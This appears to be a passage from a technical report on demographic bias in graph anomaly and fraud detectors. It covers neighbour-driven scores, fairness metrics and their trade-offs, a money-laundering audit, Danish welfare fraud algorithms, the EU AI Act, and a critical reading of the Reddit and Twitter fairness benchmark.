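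The variance model is meant to catch accounts with contacts in several communities, so it treats someone who connects two communities as suspicious. Huang and colleagues say that a famous person with many friends is not an outlier if those friends all belong to the person's own circle, but that people from different communities with strong ties to each other can be.

In the toy model, each neighbour's value is +1 or −1, so the variance of the neighbours' values is 4h(1 − h), which is highest for people with evenly mixed contacts. The table compares the three scores, using the CoLA example with 90 percent same-group edges.

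| Same-group contacts | Squared rebuilding error, 4(1 − h)² | Variance of neighbours, 4h(1 − h) | Mismatch with surroundings, 0.2 − 0.4h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 1.96 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 0 | 0.20 |

Someone whose contacts all come from the other group has the highest reconstruction error but zero variance among those contacts. The two scores add up to 4(1 − h), where h is the share of same-group contacts, so the total rises steadily as that share falls. VGOD standardises the two scores before adding them, so their weights in the sum depend on the graph.

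The variance is also the same for both groups when edges form at random, since 4 × 0.13 × 0.87 equals 4 × 0.87 × 0.13. The variance model would not single out the 13 percent minority in the earlier example, but the rebuilding model would.

Training tends to make the variance model more sensitive to group membership, because it selects descriptions that vary little among an account's real neighbours and a lot among randomly chosen accounts. If 90 percent of each account's contacts are in its own group and the groups are equal in size, the group feature has a variance of 0.36 among real neighbours and about 1 among random accounts. A feature unrelated to the edges varies equally in both, so it does not help. The model will therefore favour features that track group membership, along with any others that predict who knows whom.

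Unless the user adds self-loops, the variance part of an account's score depends only on its contacts, not on its own features. Huang and colleagues showed this by giving some nodes the features of very different nodes. The variance model did no better than chance at finding the altered nodes, with AUC-ROC between 0.47 and 0.51 on four graphs.

The variance score can still find real offenders. On a graph from the Chinese social network Weibo with labelled outliers, a version with self-loops reached an AUC-ROC of 0.92 on its own. The outliers had very diverse features but were closely connected to each other, so their neighbourhoods were unusually varied. A detector that ignored neighbours to avoid demographic bias might miss such clusters.

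### What happens when only the neighbours change

Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing a node's neighbours is enough to raise its anomaly score. They chose 10 percent of the nodes in each of four graphs and replaced all their neighbours with random nodes from other communities. The chosen nodes kept their own features and number of edges. Three of the graphs were citation networks, in which a community is a research topic, and the fourth came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The table shows the AUC-ROC for detecting the altered nodes.

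| Detector | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINANT | 0.838 | 0.770 | 0.853 | 0.917 |
| CONAD | 0.793 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.495 |
| CoLA | 0.658 | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.632 |
| VGOD's variance model | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.858 | 0.958 |

DOMINANT ranked an altered node above an unaltered one 77 to 92 percent of the time, and every detector did clearly better than chance, except CONAD on Flickr. This is direct evidence that a node's score can rise because of its neighbours, even when the node itself has not changed.

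The figures are probably optimistic. Huang and colleagues stopped training each detector when its AUC-ROC peaked, which requires labels that a real user would not have. They also used whichever of a detector's scores performed best. In *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025) found that most studies of such detectors choose settings arbitrarily or using labels. Results depend heavily on these settings, so published accuracy tends to be overstated.

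The experiment also does not show what would happen with demographic groups. It included no sensitive attribute or fairness measure, and research topics probably differ more in their features than men and women on a social network do. Most of the graphs have many communities, so random outside neighbours are varied. With only two groups, someone whose contacts all come from the other group would have neighbours who are alike. Consistent with this, the variance model was barely better than DOMINANT on PubMed, whose papers cover only three topics.

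None of the detector studies cited so far repeated the experiment with demographic groups. Such a test would keep every account's features and number of contacts the same, replace some contacts in one group with contacts in the other, and record the change in scores and in the false-positive-rate gap. Neo and colleagues instead deleted political leaning from the features and left the edges unchanged. The experiment that weakened same-group edges in the NBA graph used models trained to predict a label, not anomaly detectors. The claim that demographic sorting raises some people's anomaly scores through their contacts therefore rests on the formulas and on tests with other kinds of community.

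### Small groups and the training loss

A detector can also rebuild a small group badly because the group is small, regardless of its edges. Training minimises an error summed over all accounts, so a group with few members has little influence on the result. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* calls this representation disparity and identifies it as a key cause of unfair detection. The model learns the minority's normal behaviour poorly and may mistake it for an anomaly.

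Suppose a feature is normally 0 for majority members and 1 for minority members, and the minority makes up 13 percent of accounts. If a very simple model can only rebuild the same value for everyone, the value with the smallest average squared error is 0.13. The squared error is then 0.017 for each majority member and 0.757 for each minority member, about 45 times as much. If the groups were equal in size, the best value would be 0.5 and both errors would be 0.25.

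The factor of 45 is the same as in the earlier example with random edges, where each account's neighbours were a random sample of the population and their mean was therefore close to the population average. A small minority can therefore have high errors for either reason, and which one is responsible cannot be determined from a difference in scores between groups.

A model with enough capacity could rebuild both groups well, so the problem depends on how much the detector compresses the data. PyGOD's version of DOMINANT reduces each account to 64 numbers by default, while the Reddit accounts have 385 features. Under such limits, training can lower the average error more by improving results for the majority. Lowering every majority member's error by 0.1 reduces the average by 0.087, but the same improvement for the minority reduces it by 0.013.

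*Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* takes the idea from earlier work and does not test it in isolation. Such a test could involve training a detector without edges and varying only the minority's share of the data. If the minority's errors rose as its share fell, edges could not be the cause of that rise.

### Guilt by association in supervised detection

Supervised detectors, which train on labelled accounts, use contacts differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* gives the example of FdGars, which looks for fraudulent reviewers. It labels a small number of obvious fraudsters based on their features, then trains a graph convolutional network on these labels and the network of users. The trained model can label the remaining users.

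Even without treating unusual contacts as suspicious, such a model can learn that people connected to known fraudsters are more likely to be fraudsters themselves, which researchers call guilt by association. This is often true because fraudsters work together or share accounts. But the records include only detected fraud, and investigators may have looked harder in one group than in another.

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same true fraud rate, but investigators have recorded fraud for 2 percent of group A and 4 percent of group B. If 90 percent of each person's contacts are in that person's own group, the average recorded rate among a group A member's contacts is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 percent. For a group B member it is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 percent. If contacts were split evenly between the groups, both averages would be 3 percent.

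Even averages this small can produce a large difference in flags. Suppose everyone has ten contacts and the detector flags anyone with at least one recorded fraudster among them. It then flags about 20 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B. If fraud is unrelated to a person's contacts, each group's rate is the same for honest people and real fraudsters. The demographic parity, equal opportunity and false-positive-rate gaps are then all 12 percentage points when measured against true fraud status.

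A graph convolutional network averages features instead of labels, but the effect can be similar. If the groups differ in their features, the network can learn to associate the features common in group B with more recorded fraud, and averaging over neighbours then makes those features more prominent.

Investigations guided by the scores can preserve the imbalance. If the platform divides its checks between the groups in proportion to the averages of 2.2 and 3.8 percent, group B receives 63 percent of them. Since the true rates are equal, group B will also account for about 63 percent of newly found fraud, slightly less than its 67 percent share in the original records, so the difference would shrink slowly. If the platform checks only the highest-scoring accounts, group B's share could be much larger and the imbalance could grow.

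These figures are invented, and the bias would be difficult to test for directly. The true fraud rate is unknown because investigators have not checked every account, so an evaluation that uses their records would treat the undetected fraudsters in group A as honest. To measure the bias, a platform would need to investigate a random sample of accounts from both groups, whatever their scores.

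## Who is harmed by which error, and which measure shows it

A platform that investigated a random sample of accounts could count the innocent people flagged and the offenders missed in each group. These mistakes harm different people, so no single gap between groups can measure both. Chang and colleagues warn of both when they say that biased detectors may focus unfairly on some groups and neglect others.

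### Innocent people flagged, offenders missed

A false flag harms the person flagged, who may lose an account, wait for a payment or have to prove something to an investigator. The false-positive-rate gap is the difference between the two groups in how often innocent members are flagged.

When a detector misses an offender, the error benefits the offender and harms the victims. In a network where most connections are within groups, most of the victims probably belong to the offender's own group. For example, a spammer whose contacts are 90 percent from their own group sends about nine in ten messages to that group. If a detector catches 80 percent of the spammers in one group and 60 percent in the other, the second group receives more undetected spam. The equal opportunity gap shows this difference, but if offenders mostly target the other group, the group with the lower detection rate is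 not the one harmed most.

Most papers on fair graph learning report the equal opportunity gap and the demographic parity gap. Chang and colleagues follow this custom, although their introduction names both harms. Neither gap directly shows how innocent people fare. If a share p of a group is anomalous, then

share flagged = p × (share of anomalies caught) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate)

The parity gap compares groups' flag rates, which mix correct flags with wrong ones. The equal opportunity gap compares only their catch rates. Readers could calculate a group's false-positive rate from its flag rate, its catch rate and p, the share of its members who are actual positives, but papers usually report only the absolute differences between groups.

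The parity gap is a good substitute for the false-positive gap when a detector flags far more accounts than there are anomalies. PyGOD's default setting flags 10 percent of accounts. If 0.1 percent are anomalous, at least 99 of every 100 flagged accounts belong to innocent people, and each group's flag rate is within 0.1 points of its false-positive rate. In benchmarks where a tenth or a fifth of the nodes are anomalies, the two gaps can differ widely.

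False-positive rates are often small, so the difference between two groups' rates can look negligible even when their ratio is large. Rates of 0.4 and 2 percent differ by only 1.6 percentage points, but innocent members of the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation.

### When one group has more anomalies

Suppose a platform has two groups of 1,000 accounts. Group A contains 100 true anomalies and group B contains 20. The table compares a perfect detector with two others. The second detector ranks accounts perfectly within each group but must flag 60 in each. The third flags 100 in each group and catches 80 percent of the anomalies in both.

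| | Perfect detector | 60 flags per group | Equal flags and equal catch rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: anomalies caught, of 100 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Group A: innocent accounts flagged, of 900 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Group B: anomalies caught, of 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Group B: innocent accounts flagged, of 980 | 0 | 40 | 84 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
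| False-positive-rate gap | 0 | 0.041 | 0.063 |

The perfect detector has a parity gap of 0.08, which is the difference between the groups' anomaly rates. The detector in the last column has a value of zero for both of the gaps that papers usually report, but it flags 8.6 percent of group B's innocent members and 2.2 percent of group A's. Group B has fewer offenders, so the detector has to flag more of its innocent members to reach the same flag rate as in group A.

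In the Reddit and Twitter data, the correlation between political leaning and the anomaly label is 0.80 and 0.90, respectively. For two yes/no variables like these, the squared Pearson correlation equals the difference in anomaly rates between the political camps multiplied by the difference in political make-up between anomalous and normal accounts. Neither difference can exceed 1, so if the published figures are Pearson correlations, the anomaly rates must differ by at least 0.64 on Reddit and 0.81 on Twitter. A detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would have parity gaps at least that large, so any method that brings the gap close to zero on these graphs must disagree with many of the labels.

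### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

An investigator might also want a flag to mean the same thing in both groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this conflicts with equal error rates whenever the groups' base rates differ. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are truly anomalous. Rearranging its definition gives

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (share of anomalies caught)

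Suppose 10 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B are anomalous, and a detector has a precision of 80 percent and catches 80 percent of anomalies in both groups. Its false-positive rate is then 2.2 percent in group A and 0.4 percent in group B. Innocent members of group A are more than five times as likely to be flagged, only because anomalies are more common in their group.

The platform could instead give both groups a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent and a catch rate of 80 percent. Precision in group B then falls to 42 percent, so more than half of the people flagged there are innocent. Separate cut-offs for the two groups could move the detector between these outcomes, but the platform would need to know everyone's group.

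Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if, among accounts with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 percent are anomalous in each group. The average score in a group must then equal its anomaly rate p. Let y be the average score of anomalies and x the average score of normal accounts, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then

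p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, so x = p(1 − y)/(1 − p)

If scores are calibrated within each group, two groups with different anomaly rates can have the same average score for anomalies and the same average score for normal accounts only if the predictions are perfect. Suppose 10% of accounts in group A and 2% in group B are anomalies. If anomalies average 0.7 in both groups, normal accounts must average 0.033 in group A and 0.006 in group B. Adjusting the averaging step or the edges cannot remove this conflict.

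Reconstruction errors are not probabilities, so most unsupervised graph detectors are not calibrated. The conflict still applies to their flags, because every set of flags has a precision and a false-positive rate. An innocent person has reason to care about the false-positive rate, since other group members' offences are not their fault. Someone who has already been flagged may care more about precision, which determines how seriously an investigator should take the flag.

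### For and against equal flag rates

Demographic parity needs no labels, which is the argument for it. In the earlier example of guilt by association, the recorded fraud rates were 2 percent in group A and 4 percent in group B. Suppose the true rate is 4 percent in both, so that investigators found half of the fraud in group A and all of it in group B. Measured against those records, a detector that reproduces them exactly has an equal opportunity gap and a false-positive-rate gap of zero. But it catches only 50 percent of the actual fraud in group A, compared with 100 percent in group B. Only the parity gap, at two percentage points, gives any sign of the problem.

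The argument against parity is that it forces errors when the groups really do offend at different rates. In the table, group A has 100 offenders and group B has 20, so any common flag rate between 2 and 10 percent causes at least 80 mistakes. Flagging 60 people in each group, for example, misses at least 40 offenders in group A and wrongly flags at least 40 people in group B, so the extra false flags all fall on the group that offends less.

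The disagreement therefore depends on whether the labels are accurate, which can't be checked using the labels themselves. On Reddit and Twitter, their accuracy depends partly on who decided which sites spread misinformation. Label bias is a stronger reason for parity when labels come from selective investigation, as with much fraud and money laundering, than when they record a later event that nobody had to investigate, such as a missed loan payment. Past discrimination may still have helped cause that later event.

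### The false-positive shortcut

A model can also have a small parity gap because it barely distinguishes between nodes. If it predicts the positive class for every node, the flag rate and catch rate are 100 percent in both groups, so both of the usual gaps are zero. *FairGSE* describes this as a shortcut that fairness training can encourage, and gives evidence from the Credit graph, where 78 percent of the 30,000 nodes are positive. The table gives results for a plain graph convolutional network and six published methods for making such networks fairer, in percent or percentage points.

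| Method | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 14.63 | 12.31 | 45.96 |
| EDITS | 11.54 | 9.66 | 42.73 |
| FairINV | 4.85 | 3.17 | 70.86 |
| FairVGNN | 3.06 | 1.43 | 90.70 |
| DAB-GNN | 1.61 | 1.34 | 78.36 |
| FairGP | 0.74 | 0.87 | 84.67 |
| FairSIN | 0.52 | 0.40 | 99.76 |

FairSIN has the smallest gaps and predicted the positive class for almost every node, which its accuracy doesn't show. Its accuracy of 77.88 percent is higher than the plain network's 75.71 percent, but a model that always predicts "positive" would get about 78 percent. That model would also match FairSIN's 87.56 percent F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate.

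FairSIN's AUC-ROC was 71.99 percent, against 74.07 for the plain network, so it ranked the nodes nearly as well. Its predictions failed mostly because the cut-off put almost every node on the same side. A higher cut-off might make the predictions useful again, but it could also bring back the gap between groups.

Imbalanced labels seem to be part of the cause. On Pokec-n, where labels are nearly balanced (51 percent of nodes are positive), FairSIN's false-positive rate was 23.92 percent, slightly below the plain network's 27.06. The shortcut is also at least partly avoidable on Credit, where *FairGSE*'s reweighting method had a false-positive rate of 41.45 percent and a parity gap of 5.09.

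The false-positive-rate gap would not expose the shortcut either. If a model wrongly predicts the positive class for 99.76 percent of all negative nodes, both groups' rates must be close to 100 percent unless one group is tiny, so only the rate itself shows the failure.

An anomaly detector can eliminate the gaps between groups in false-positive rate and catch rate by flagging nobody. If it must flag a fixed number of accounts, choosing them at random also gives gaps of zero on average. Evaluators therefore need each named group's false-positive rate and catch rate, as well as the differences between groups.

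### Country and behaviour in money-laundering detection

Error rates show that groups fare differently, but not why. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026), Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues from the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and the bank UBS tried to separate the reasons. They asked how a model's flags would change if an account's country were different.

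They used an artificial dataset of 5,078,345 transactions between 515,088 accounts over 18 days, of which about 0.1 percent are money laundering. The data contain no customer information, so they inferred each account's country from the name of its bank or, failing that, from the currency its bank used most. The country results are therefore not evidence about real countries. They also gave each account a behaviour score, which rises with the number and value of its transactions.

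Multerer and colleagues measure the total effect of country as the change in the share of transactions flagged when they set the country to, say, France instead of the United States. The direct effect is the change when the behaviour score stays at the value predicted for the United States. The mediated effect is the rest of the total effect, which arises because the predicted behaviour also changes with country. They treat the direct effect as unfair and the mediated effect as potentially acceptable, since banks have a legitimate interest in behaviour.

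The audit covered XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees that ignores the network, and two graph neural networks, GIN and PNA. GIN sums the descriptions of a node's neighbours, while PNA summarises them in several ways and combines the results. In the table, an effect of 1 means a rise equal to the model's flag rate for the United States. The average effect size ignores the sign and is based on the published figures for 21 countries.

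| Model | F1 without country and behaviour | F1 with both | Median direct effect | Average size of direct effect | Median mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.15 |

GIN gained most from the extra features and had by far the largest direct effects. Multerer and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but PNA was the most accurate model and its effects were close to zero by comparison, so accuracy did not require heavy reliance on country. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from three models.

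GIN's direct effect was negative for 13 of the 21 countries, meaning fewer flags than for the United States. The largest effect, 5.90, was for Saudi Arabia, where 0.45 percent of transactions in the artificial data are laundering, compared with 0.10 percent for the United States. GIN had probably learned this real difference in the labels, so the base-rate dispute applies here too. The model treats an innocent Saudi account as riskier because other Saudi accounts launder more. Base rates do not explain every effect, since France had the second-largest, 1.71, with the same laundering rate as the United States.

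The mediated effect may not be harmless. Multerer and colleagues give the example of international students, who often have new accounts and send money across borders. Regulators list both as warning signs, so a detector can flag these students disproportionately without using nationality.

The audit does not measure any effect of country on who pays whom. To create the alternative world, the researchers changed the label of every account from a country at once but kept all transactions in place. The figures do include the effect of averaging over neighbours whose labels changed. PNA reached an F1 of 0.56 without any country feature, so the network of payments held most of the information it needed, and that network may also reflect country. PNA's small effects in the audit do not rule this out, because the audit left the network unchanged.

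The audit also does not report false-positive rates by country, but it does give precision, which indicates the overall burden on innocent customers. With the extra features, about 86 percent of the transactions XGBoost flagged were legitimate, compared with 61 percent for GIN and 40 percent for PNA.

### Family and household ties in Danish welfare checks

Some authorities already score people partly by their relationships to others. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes fraud control at Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish authority that pays pensions, child benefits and other support. The authority merges registers of family, household and business relationships, and its algorithms select people for investigators to examine.

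An algorithm called "Really Single" looks for people who claim a supplement for single parents or pensioners but may have a partner. It is an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that splits the data repeatedly and treats people who separate quickly from the rest as outliers. Its inputs include whether someone has lived with a partner and how large the home is. Another algorithm, a supervised model trained on about 30 known cases, looks for fictitious jobs behind maternity claims. One of its inputs is whether the claimant's family owns or runs the employer.

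These models receive relationships as columns in a table, so they do not average over contacts as a graph neural network does. But "Really Single" also treats unusual ties as suspicious. Officials told Amnesty International that an address with far too many residents for its size would count as a sign of fraud. Amnesty International cites a 2022 study of older people in Denmark, which found that 3 percent of the Danish majority shared a home with children and grandchildren, compared with 14 percent of Arab elders, 22 percent of those from Turkey and 41 percent of those from Pakistan. An outlier detector that learns mainly from majority households could therefore flag a living arrangement that is common in some minorities as an anomaly.

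The authority told Amnesty International that 54 percent of the cases its control unit opened from "Really Single" in 2023 were legitimate, meaning the investigations found nothing wrong. This share is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate. Calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of honest recipients the algorithm scored.

Even if the figure were 54 percent in every ethnic group, innocent people could be at greater risk of investigation in some groups than in others. Suppose the algorithm catches half the fraud in each of two groups, and the true fraud rates are 1 and 2 percent. By Chouldechova's formula, the false-positive rates are 0.6 and 1.2 percent, so honest members of the second group are twice as likely to be investigated.

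Nobody outside Udbetaling Danmark can check whether its models are biased. The authority refused Amnesty International's request for demographic data on the people scored, saying that it did not hold such data and overwrites past risk classifications. Amnesty International accepts that deleting the data protects privacy, but deletion also prevents any test for bias, so it asks the authority to keep aggregate statistics by group. The evidence in Amnesty International's report shows a risk of discrimination but does not measure its size. Udbetaling Danmark rejects the finding that its models have built-in discriminatory structures, and says that a caseworker reviews every case before any action.

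In one case described in interviews, the municipality investigated whether a couple married for 46 years should count as separated because the wife had moved to a nursing home for her disability. An official of the charity Dane Age said that pensioners become anxious when the authority suspects them of living with someone, because living alone is hard to prove.

### Fraud detection under the EU AI Act

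The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on high-risk systems, which it lists by purpose in an annex. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the intended purpose alone decides whether a system is on the list. Whether a detector uses a person's connections therefore makes no difference to that question. The guidelines treat different kinds of fraud detection very differently:

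- A tool that flags applications for essential public benefits as possible fraud is high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.
- A tool that detects financial fraud falls outside the credit-scoring category if that is its main purpose, even if a lender also uses its output to assess credit.
- A money-laundering detector also falls outside that category, unless the same system serves to assess creditworthiness.

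An innocent person flagged by a bank's fraud detector may therefore have less protection under this act than one flagged by a welfare agency's detector, although the mistake is the same. Human review does not take a system off the list, so the Danish authority's point about caseworkers would not exempt its system. Amnesty International argues that the Danish system amounts to social scoring, which the act bans. Udbetaling Danmark disputes this, saying that its checks have a clear purpose and are proportionate.

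The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect for most of these systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most systems on the list to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and mainly gave the EU more time.

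## What tests of existing detectors found

Checking a detector for bias requires its error rates for each group, and authorities such as Udbetaling Danmark do not keep those figures. Published measurements therefore come from public test graphs. *FairSNA* (2022), a survey of fairness in social network analysis, reports that Davidson and Ravi ran five classic anomaly detectors in an early comparison and found the outputs unfair. Neo and colleagues later built the Reddit and Twitter graphs, which remain the main test that combines real edges, real behaviour and a sensitive attribute. Zhou and colleagues still used the Twitter graph in 2026, but to study rare anomalies and missing data, not fairness.

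### Two labels from the same links

The Reddit graph has 9,892 users and 1.2 million edges, and the Twitter graph has 47,712 users and 469,000 edges. Neo and colleagues inferred both the politics and the misconduct of these users from the websites they linked to. They used two pairs of lists from an earlier dataset, FACTOID. One pair has 1,577 misinformation sites and 571 real-news sites, and the other has 142 left-leaning sites and 777 right-leaning sites. For each pair, they labeled a user by the kind of site the user linked to more often.

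If a site is on both the right-leaning list and the misinformation list, every post that links to it therefore moves the user towards both labels. Some of the correlation between politics and misinformation may come from this overlap, although Neo and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found the two to be related. Errors in the lists can also affect both labels. If the lists misjudge a popular outlet, some of its readers end up with the wrong group and the wrong anomaly label.

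Because of this overlap, a detector can become more accurate on this benchmark, and less fair, by learning users' political leaning. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 150 lean right, and 90 of its 100 misinformation spreaders are among those 150. A detector that ranks every right-leaning user above every left-leaning one, and uses no other information, has an AUC-ROC of 0.92. If the platform flags the top 150 users, it catches all 90 right-leaning spreaders and none of the 10 left-leaning ones, and it wrongly flags all 60 right-leaning users who don't spread misinformation. The equal opportunity gap and the false-positive-rate gap are both 1.

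The labels have other weaknesses:

- The rule compares counts and ignores volume. Someone who posts 40 links to misinformation and 41 to real news is normal, while someone who posts two and one is an anomaly. A link posted to criticise an article counts like any other.
- The right-leaning list is more than five times as long as the left-leaning one. If the shorter list omits more of the sites people use, some left-leaning users have few links that count, and one or two stray links decide their group.
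- The Twitter users come from a study's list of people who had posted misinformation about COVID-19. By that description, many of the 93 percent who count as normal have shared misinformation too, just less often than real news.
- Some of the Twitter accounts are probably not people. Neo and colleagues publish a list of accounts that a bot-detection tool scored above 0.9. A false flag on a bot harms nobody, but it counts in the gaps like any other.

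The published correlation of 0.896 between politics and anomaly on Twitter may not be a Pearson correlation, because Neo and colleagues do not name the coefficient they used. For two yes/no variables, the Pearson correlation is called phi, and it can reach 1 only if both variables split the users in the same proportions. If a share p of users are anomalies and a larger share q lean right, phi is highest when every anomaly leans right, and it then equals √(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))). With 6.7 percent anomalies, a phi of 0.896 is possible only if right-leaning users make up no more than about 8 percent of all users. The earlier calculation that anomaly rates in the two camps must differ by at least 0.81 on Twitter assumed a Pearson correlation, so it may not hold. The Reddit figure of 0.802 may come from the same unnamed method, so it is safer to read both correlations as signs of a strong association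 than to calculate anomaly rates from them.

### Four unmodified detectors

Neo and colleagues ran DOMINANT, CONAD, CoLA and VGOD twenty times each, with the default settings from PyGOD or the methods' own documentation, and the table gives the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision an investigator sees when working down the ranking. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of anomalies in the data, which is 0.137 on Reddit and 0.067 on Twitter.

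| Graph | Detector | AUC-ROC | AUPRC | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | CoLA | 0.453 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Reddit | CONAD | 0.608 | 0.200 | 0.132 | 0.055 |
| Reddit | DOMINANT | 0.608 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.057 |
| Reddit | VGOD | 0.721 | 0.394 | 0.427 | 0.472 |
| Twitter | CoLA | 0.443 | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Twitter | CONAD | 0.558 | 0.087 | 0.038 | 0.044 |
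| Twitter | DOMINANT | 0.560 | 0.088 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Twitter | VGOD | 0.736 | 0.159 | 0.124 | 0.111 |

VGOD was the most accurate detector on both graphs and had the widest parity gaps. On Reddit, its opportunity gap was about eight times DOMINANT's. Neo and colleagues conclude that pursuing accuracy makes these detectors less fair, but this depends heavily on VGOD. DOMINANT and CONAD had nearly identical results on every measure, and CoLA ranked users worse than chance, yet its opportunity gap on Reddit was three times theirs. Accuracy also doesn't explain the difference between platforms. VGOD was slightly more accurate on Twitter than on Reddit, but its opportunity gap on Twitter was less than a quarter as large.

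CoLA's published AUPRC of 0.032 on Reddit must be a misprint or a calculation mistake. When 13.7 percent of users are misinformation spreaders, even a detector that ranked every spreader below every other user would score about 0.07. The error does not affect the gaps, but it is a reason to treat CoLA's other Reddit figures with caution.

Neo and colleagues interpret their results to mean that misinformation among right-leaning users is currently difficult to detect. The gaps do not establish this, because they are absolute differences and do not show which political group's spreaders the detectors missed more often.

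VGOD's parity gap of 0.427 means that it flagged at least 43 percent of the users in the more heavily flagged group. If the researchers kept PyGOD's default of flagging the top 10 percent of users, that group can make up at most 23 percent of all users, because a larger group would push the total above 10 percent. The benchmark doesn't report false-positive rates by group, so it is unknown how many of these users were wrongly flagged.

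Rerunning the benchmark with newer software may not reproduce CoLA's figures. Neo and colleagues used PyGOD 0.3, in which CoLA collects an account's surroundings by random walk, as the original method does. In version 1.1, CoLA samples neighbours instead. CoLA did no better than chance on either graph, so its gaps between groups depend on whatever its scores happen to correlate with, and the new sampling could change them.

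### Deleting political leaning

The Reddit dataset has 384 feature columns that encode a user's posts and one that holds the user's political leaning. Neo and colleagues deleted the political leaning column, left the edges unchanged, and reran the detectors.

| Detector | AUC-ROC with the column | AUC-ROC without it | Opportunity gap with the column | Opportunity gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
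| CoLA | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.177 | 0.035 |
| CONAD | 0.608 | 0.609 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| DOMINANT | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| VGOD | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.472 | 0.471 |

Without the camp column, VGOD still caught spreaders in the two camps at rates 47 points apart. A detector's scores depend only on its inputs, so something in the remaining inputs must differ between the camps. Researchers call this leakage. The result is strongest for VGOD because CONAD and DOMINANT had small gaps from the start.

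Leakage in this sense can occur without the detector inferring anyone's politics. For example, if spreaders in one camp post more often than spreaders in the other, they get more edges in the Reddit graph, and a detector that reacts to the number or variety of contacts would treat the camps differently. The removed column, one of 385, may also have had little weight in the scores, in which case nothing needed to replace it.

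Either of the remaining inputs, the post encodings or the edges, could be responsible for the gap. The encodings probably carry political information, because people who link to right-leaning outlets tend to write about different things. The edges come from shared forums, some of which are partisan. The researchers kept both inputs, so the test cannot separate their effects. A cleaner design would also run each detector without the edges, and again with the real edges but random numbers in place of the encodings. If the gap survived only in the second run, the edges would be enough to produce it.

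CoLA was the exception. Neo and colleagues suspect that political leaning gave it a useful contrast signal, because CoLA learns to match accounts with their surroundings. This agrees with the earlier toy model, in which CoLA learned, without any information about wrongdoing, that group membership predicts edges. The political leaning column, when available, is the clearest indicator of group membership. Although the gap fell, CoLA was still not useful, because it ranked users worse than chance.

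The features that Neo and colleagues list for Twitter are post encodings, age group, gender, number of favourites, and whether the account is verified or belongs to an organisation. The list does not include political leaning, the sensitive attribute. If it is complete, all of the Twitter gaps in the first table arose without political leaning as an input.

### Measuring bias in the features and in the edges

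Neo and colleagues explain the wide gaps on Reddit with two measures introduced in *EDITS* (2021), a method for removing bias from graph data. Both use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values in one group would have to move to match the distribution in the other. With groups of equal size, it is the average difference between values of the same rank. If four users in one group post 1, 2, 3 and 6 links a day and four in the other post 2, 3, 5 and 8, the differences are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the distance is 1.5.

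Attribute bias is this distance between the two sensitive groups, averaged over all feature columns. Structural bias is the same average after the features have spread along the edges for up to two steps, so it also reflects who is connected to whom. Neo and colleagues describe attribute bias in their main text as a comparison between anomalies and normal users, but their formula compares the sensitive groups, as *EDITS* does. The table gives both measures in ten-thousandths.

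| Graph | Attribute bias | Structural bias | Structural divided by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.3 | 104 | 1.6 |
| Credit | 24.6 | 44.5 | 1.8 |
| Bail | 9.5 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Pokec-z | 4.3 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Pokec-n | 5.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Reddit | 22.2 | 4.55 | 0.2 |
| Twitter | 9.14 | 6.38 | 0.7 |

All four detectors had larger opportunity and parity gaps on Reddit than on Twitter. Neo and colleagues say the features are responsible, because Reddit's attribute bias is 2.4 times Twitter's while its structural bias is somewhat lower. The comparison involves only two graphs, which also differ in their share of anomalies, what an edge means and the average number of neighbours.

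The measures also omit how much individuals vary within each group, recording only how far apart the groups are. In the earlier example of averaging over ten neighbours, the distance between the groups fell, yet an observer's success at guessing an individual's group rose from 60 to 74 percent. A measure based only on distance would have shown an improvement.

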